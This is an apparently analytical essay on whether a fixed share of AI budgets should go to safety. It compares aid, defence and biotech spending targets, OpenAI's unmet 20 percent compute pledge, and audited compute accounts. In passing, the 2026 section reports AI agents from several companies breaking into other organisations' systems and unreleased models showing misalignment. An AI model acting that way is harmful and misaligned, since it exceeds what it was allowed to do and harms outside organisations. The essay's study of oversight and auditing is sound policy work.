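Overall, official aid moved away from the target, falling from 0.54 percent of rich countries' income in 1961 to about 0.33 percent in 2024. The United States and several European governments have made large cuts since. Clemens and Moss found that major English-language newspapers mentioned the target 45 times from 1980 to 1984 and 381 times from 1990 to 1994. Over the decade that followed, the target became better known, but aid fell as a share of income, probably because the end of the Cold War had removed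 one of the main reasons for giving it.

Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Luxembourg and the Netherlands were above the aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2005. That year six more European countries promised to reach it by 2015, but of those only Britain did. Clemens and Moss judged that the target had probably succeeded as a lobbying tool in Europe, but they thought it did harm in the United States, the country it was aimed at. President Nixon's advisers avoided endorsing it because they expected Congress to react badly, and Henry Kissinger wrote of an "aversion to targetry".

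Britain's aid target shows that a fixed spending share can fail even after it becomes law. In 2015 Parliament made it a legal duty to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid, but a government that missed the target had only to explain itself to Parliament. Ministers cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021, after the pandemic hit, and the new figure then worked as a ceiling. International rules let a donor count the first year of support for refugees at home as aid, and in 2022 Britain spent more than a quarter of its aid on refugees inside Britain. Because the total was fixed, that money came out of programmes abroad, even though Britain still met its 0.5 percent target.

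A safety share could become a ceiling in the same way. If a ministry has to spend 10 percent on safety, and an expensive new duty such as testing models for the police counts as safety spending, it can pay for the tests by cutting safety research grants and still report the same share.

### Which precedents resemble AI safety

The biotechnology and genome shares, and the one that campaigners sought for nanotechnology, have the same structure as the AI proposals. In each case, the body that promotes the technology also pays people to look for its problems, and it has reasons to keep that work small or harmless. American law set 2 percent for biotechnology risks and 5 percent for the ethics of genetics. Campaigners for nanotechnology safety asked for 10 percent and got about 5 percent on the most generous count. The one-third share proposed for AI is more than three times the highest of these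 figures.

That means no legislature can point to a case in which a one-third share worked in a programme of this kind, but it doesn't show that a third is too much. Biotechnology officials thought of risk research as a check on a product that mostly worked, while many of the researchers who ask for a third think nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. The closest example in size is another NATO rule, under which members should spend at least 20 percent of their defence budgets on major equipment and related research. ICDS expects every ally except Norway to do so this year. But defence ministries like buying equipment, and equipment is easy to distinguish from salaries.

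The relabelling problem would probably be worse for AI than for any of the five fields. Studying whether an engineered plant spreads its genes does little to make better crops, so a biotechnology researcher gains little by disguising one kind of project as the other. The projects in the nanotechnology dispute were fairly easy to sort once someone read them. In AI, the same experiment often advances both safety and capability, as with RLHF.

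The NATO and aid targets resemble a safety spending share only in their politics, so a well-known argument against the aid target applies only partly to AI. Clemens and Moss ask why Ghana's needs should depend on the size of the French economy. In AI, capability spending produces the danger, so more of it plausibly creates more work for safety researchers. The objection still applies to the level of the share, because the size of an AI budget doesn't show whether the safety work costs 2 percent of it or 40 percent.

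### What moved money

| Share | What makes spenders comply | What happened to spending |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology risk, 1 then 2% | The department must withhold the money by law | Reached a few million dollars a year |
| Genome ethics, 3 to 5% | Funders' own policy, then law | Grew with the genome budget |
| Nanotechnology risk, 10% sought | Audits and hearings | Rose to about 5% as reported |
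| Defence, 2% | Common definition, public figures, threats | Fell until 2014, then rose to 2.3% |
| Aid, 0.7% | Common definition, public figures | Fell from 0.54% to 0.33% |

The aid target was as public as NATO's and also had an official definition, so publicity can't explain why some targets succeeded and others failed. Laws that set money aside before anyone else could spend it worked most reliably, but the amounts were small enough that few people had a reason to fight them. Congress could give ethicists 5 percent of one NIH centre's budget without greatly reducing any geneticist's funding. A rule that took a third would have met organised opposition, and Britain's experience suggests that governments may stop meeting a legally required share once it becomes expensive.

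Large fixed shares have moved large sums only when spenders had a separate reason to want the spending. Eastern European governments wanted tanks, and voters in Norway and Sweden supported aid. A government might want AI safety research for its own sake after a serious accident, or because its insurers or its army could not use systems they didn't trust. Without such a reason, the precedents suggest that safety's share would rise by a few percentage points, with much of the increase coming from relabeled spending.

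Raising one spending share can also mean cutting another. In February 2025 the British government said it would cut aid again, to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, to pay for more defence. Aid and defence both had long-standing international spending targets. Parliament had written only the aid target into law, but the government was more worried about Russia than about missing that target.

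## The ratio as a tool of accountability and political pressure

When the British government cut aid to pay for defence, anyone could see how far below 0.7 percent it had gone, because campaigners had made the number familiar. Supporters of a safety share want the same for AI. They can concede that nobody has derived the one-third figure and still argue that a number gives outsiders a hold on spenders who would otherwise offer only assurances. Their argument has four premises:

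1. Outsiders can compare a number with a promise.
2. Outsiders can see the number.
3. A shortfall costs the spender something.
4. That cost moves money to useful work.

A ministry that publishes honest accounts that nobody reads would meet only the first two conditions. The best test of all four so far is a promise that OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It called the team its main research bet but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

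Others took this as a simpler promise. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". A South China Morning Post headline also put the mission's share at a fifth of the company's computing power.

The words "secured to date" make the promise much smaller. If the machines OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total compute then tripled annually, it would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units over four years. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's compute spending is growing at that rate.

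| Reading of the pledge | Compute for safety over four years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 machines' work in each year | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of one year's work from those machines, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |

The second reading seems the most natural, but people remembered the first. OpenAI also didn't say how much of the compute it would provide each year, so strictly speaking nobody can show that it broke the promise until July 2027.

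The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. Days later, Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never received close to the promised 20 percent of compute. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, or whether it meant the same amount every year.

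In 2026 The New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is a share of all the compute OpenAI was using in 2023 and 2024, it is far below the 20 percent that the second reading implies for the first year, and below the 5 percent that the third reading implies if the company spread the compute evenly.

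OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already agreed in writing with Leike that the company had more to do. In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research. OpenAI's chief strategy officer replied that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company and that OpenAI was keeping it, but he gave no figures. The original commitment was for 20 percent of the computing resources "secured to date". The senators' question left out that phrase, as did Altman when he repeated the promise in public the day after the reply.

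The company's reading has some support in the original text, since OpenAI did expect other teams to contribute. But under that reading, outsiders would have to add up safety work across the whole company instead of asking Leike how many chips his team had. They had no way to do that, especially after OpenAI dissolved the one team whose work was clearly safety research.

So people inside the company, rather than the number, exposed the failure. They did so after their own requests had failed, and they had to talk to reporters anonymously. The number made their complaint easier to understand than "we were short of compute", which almost every research team says. It also gave the senators a yes-or-no question to ask, but when the answer was yes, they had nothing to check it against.

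OpenAI lost some researchers over the shortfall. In August, Fortune (2024) listed more departures from its safety staff, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, said that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety. The shortfall can't explain all of these departures, because Leike's complaint was broader and Schulman said he wasn't leaving for lack of support for alignment research. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic that year. If the broken promise contributed to their moves, it sent experienced people to a competitor, which may have been good for safety, but as far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI did not shift any compute to safety.

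### Counting people

After OpenAI's reply to the senators, outsiders still had no compute figures. In April 2025 CBS News asked the leading AI companies how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number. Anthropic disclosed its 6 percent figure 17 months later.

Journalists can count staff more easily than they can measure spending, because people list their jobs on public profiles and companies name their teams. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in March 2026, compared staffing across companies and estimated that only a few hundred people are responsible for making AI systems safe.

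That comparison is memorable and supports the claim that the field is small, but it is less useful as a share. If a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, hires 3,000 people for sales and customer service, its safety share falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, though the balance inside its laboratory hasn't changed. If the journalist counts only research staff, someone has to decide whether a person who builds filters against misuse is a researcher.

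Headcount is also a poor check on a promise about compute, since OpenAI could have doubled the Superalignment team without giving it any more compute. And companies have not promised a share of staff, so critics who object to a low headcount have no commitment to enforce.

### What moved compute and staff in 2026

In the second half of 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that his company was reassigning staff to safety. Supporters of a ratio could hope that attention to the share of resources that goes to safety had caused both shifts.

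OpenAI's changes began too early to be a response to the 6 percent figure, which Anthropic published a month later. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model could have critical hacking abilities, so it moved the model to more secure machines. It also paused some training for two weeks. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that the company had "shifted a lot of compute". According to the reporter who interviewed him, Altman said OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Nobody at OpenAI seems to have mentioned the 20 percent pledge.

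Chen's figure describes a change, so safety's current share of compute depends on its earlier share. If he meant percentage points of total compute, a share of 2 percent would have become 7 to 12 percent, and a share of 10 percent would have become 15 to 20. The figure rests on his word, and its significance depends on how the compute is used. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. If a company uses 100 units of compute for research and monitors half of it this way, monitoring takes 10 of the new total of 110 units, or about 9 percent. A shift as large as Chen's could therefore consist mostly of monitoring, which is useful but doesn't teach anyone how to build a safer model.

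OpenAI's own data also show that restricting a dangerous model doesn't necessarily send compute to safety. In the week after 7 August, the compute it allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and its compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The rise offset about 85 percent of the fall. Together, these figures imply that Astra-class models had started with about a quarter of the total. Some of the increase may have gone to safety work on the other models, but the figures don't separate it out.

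Anthropic's case is less clear. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It had published its safety share ten weeks earlier, so this time the order of events fits the theory.

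Amodei said he delayed training Anthropic's latest model to hold the company to a higher standard, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. The year's incidents probably still played a part. According to the dates in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between 21 July and 18 September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Google did so only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

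In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave a reason against relying on a safety share at all. He had become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies also had to slow capability development so that prevention could keep up. In November he proposed that regulators block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, and he preferred this to limits on compute.

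Amodei also did not turn the staff moves into a commitment that outsiders could check. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented his company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The measure had also changed, from compute in September to staff in November. If Anthropic has 2,000 technical staff (an invented figure) and moved 150 of them, safety's share of technical staff rose by 7.5 percentage points. If 50 of the 150 went to protecting the company's systems from hackers, the share doing safety research rose by only 5 points, and safety's share of compute might not have changed at all.

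Hiring is one mechanism that could make the ratio a tool of accountability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. A published safety share could work in the same way, since a researcher with several offers can compare percentages more easily than promises. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices decided their choice. Researchers also cannot compare employers' safety shares until at least two employers publish them using the same definition.

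### What governments have done with the figures

No national law, budget or summit declaration since October 2023 appears to set a share of AI spending for safety. About a week after the two calls for one third, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit, agreeing to cooperate on risks but setting no level of spending. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks but named no amount. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

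Legislators have mostly used the figures to ask questions, as the five senators did, and have written other kinds of obligation into law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, but the developers decide how much to spend on safety.

The calls for one third may still have had an effect. Several governments set up AI safety institutes in the same period, and a minister who hears that safety gets 2 percent may approve an institute without adopting a percentage. But the summit, the news about ChatGPT and the lobbying all happened at about the same time, so there is no good way to separate the number's effect from theirs.

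The first two premises hold better for governments than for companies, because governments publish their budgets. In April 2024, Canada announced a package of 2.4 billion Canadian dollars for AI, including 2 billion for computing and 50 million for a safety institute, or about 2 percent of the total. The true safety share could be higher if safety researchers use the computers, but an opposition politician could immediately question a minister about the 2 percent figure using only public information.

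The third premise is weak for governments. Canada had not promised any share, and few voters choose a party because of its AI research budget. A low share leads only to an awkward question in a committee, which a minister can usually answer by citing the growth in absolute spending. A government that wanted to give the question more force could ask an independent body, such as an audit office, to publish the share every year with a short explanation of any fall.

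### Disclosing a share and requiring one

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In 1975 he observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. For example, the amount of money in the economy had been a fairly good predictor of future spending. When the authorities tried to use it to set policy, banks and customers changed how they held money, and it became a less useful predictor.

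Anthropic's 6 percent figure probably reflects its accounts fairly, because the company had nothing to gain from reporting a particular number. If a law required 10 percent, the next figure would be less trustworthy. How much less would depend on how hard it is to raise the figure honestly compared with relabelling existing spending.

Suppose it costs a company m to move one percentage point of its budget from capability to real safety work. Relabelling x points costs h · x² / 2, because the first few projects are easy to call safety and later ones need bolder claims that someone may catch. The next point of relabelling then costs h · x. A company that has to reach a target will relabel until one more point would cost as much as real work:

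points relabelled = m / h.

It closes the rest of the gap with real work. If the gap is smaller than m / h, it relabels everything.

A company that only has to disclose its share has no gap to close, but each point it reports might still earn it public approval worth p. If p is less than m, the company relabels p / h points and moves no money. The table uses m = 1, p = 0.5 and a true starting share of 6 percent.

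| Rule | Weak checks (h = 0.2) | Strong checks (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the share | 2.5 points relabelled, 0 real | 1.25 relabelled, 0 real |
| Reach 10 percent | 4 relabelled, 0 real | 2.5 relabelled, 1.5 real |
| Reach 33 percent | 5 relabelled, 22 real | 2.5 relabelled, 24.5 real |

A modest requirement with weak checks is the worst combination, because it adds no safety work and the company tells the public that the share is 10 percent when it is still 6. On these numbers, disclosure alone adds no safety work either, but it distorts the reported share less. A high requirement shifts a lot of money to safety work even when the checks are weak, because a company can relabel only a limited amount of other spending.

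This last result is too optimistic. Each further point moved to safety costs the company more because it gives up more valuable capability work, so relabelling also increases, and a company facing a 33 percent requirement would spend heavily on getting the law changed. The model also leaves out the quality of the work. It counts 22 points as real because the company spends them on safety research, but a company that wants to get past an auditor will choose whatever research is cheapest to run and easiest to label as safety.

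Disclosure does better when p is greater than m. A company that competes for safety-minded researchers, or sells to hospitals and banks, may gain more from reporting a higher share than it loses by doing less capability work. For other companies, p may be negative. Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on 19 November 2026, the day it listed its shares, and had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement about its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a company under pressure both to satisfy Wall Street and to live up to its own values. Some investors may see a rise in the safety share from 6 to 12 percent as more compute that earns nothing, and a company that expected this reaction would have a reason to report a low share.

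The case for requiring a minimum share of spending to go to safety depends on strong checks and on a share high enough to justify making the reported ratio less reliable. Disclosure has lower stakes, and it also produces the data a legislature would need to set that share.

### An audited account of compute

Dean and Larsen's proposal for audited compute accounts is the most detailed plan for strong checks. They meant it to verify a slowdown, but an auditor could calculate a safety share from the same records.

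A company would first log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which chips it used and when, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For a customer's request, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trained on it. Because some chips are much faster than others, the company would convert all chip-hours into a common unit.

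The company would then sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, and count all mixed work as capability work. Every two weeks, it would report its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the outside auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classed as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. The auditor would check all of this.

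The sample is an easy and rather effective check. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute is really capability work, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects comes from that tenth is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If only a fiftieth is capability work, the chance is 45 percent for one report, but close to 100 percent over a year of fortnightly reports. The calculation assumes that readers can recognise capability work from a description, which will be harder for projects with mixed purposes.

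Even the stronger auditing that Dean and Larsen think necessary leaves an error of about 6 percent. With that error, a regulator could distinguish a company with a 6 percent safety share from one with a third, but could not tell whether a company had reached the 5 percent minimum that the AI Futures Project would start with.

Dean and Larsen also name risks that better records don't remove. Executives could lie, and people lower down could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Even if nobody sets out to deceive, staff could make each doubtful decision in the way that helps the ratio, an example of Goodhart's law. They still expect the requirement to be useful, because a chief executive who has to sign the report will want people inside the company to check it first.

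Their rule for mixed work leaves companies much less room to relabel capability work as safety, because a project that also improves a company's models doesn't count as safety spending. But the rule would do harm if a legislature used it to define a minimum safety share. Research on supervising AI work that people can't check wouldn't count toward the minimum, because developers can also train on the results. Companies would replace it with work that has no capability benefit, even if that work mattered less.

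A limit on capability work avoids that problem but doesn't fund safety either. When the company in Dean and Larsen's example slows down, the compute it uses to serve customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent of the total, which takes up about 32 of the 46 percentage points that the slowdown frees.

The consequences of publishing a false account depend on where the company publishes it. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the framework that SB 53 requires, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic has already written one framework for SB 53 and a different one that it actually follows. Dean and Larsen would move the account into financial reports as soon as possible, and Anthropic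 now has shareholders who could sue over a misleading account.

OpenAI's experience with outside assessors gives some idea of what auditors could expect. Altman pledged in September 2026 that evaluators would get the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

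A critic could judge that pledge within about ten weeks, even though it had no number in it, because people outside OpenAI know roughly what an employee can see. People have argued for more than two years over what the 20 percent pledge meant. A ministry that promises a safety share could avoid most of this argument by publishing, on the day of the promise, the total in currency, the list of programmes that count, and the amount due each year. It could then describe 30 random grants from the list, as Dean and Larsen would have companies do. Unlike a company, it would have few trade secrets to protect.
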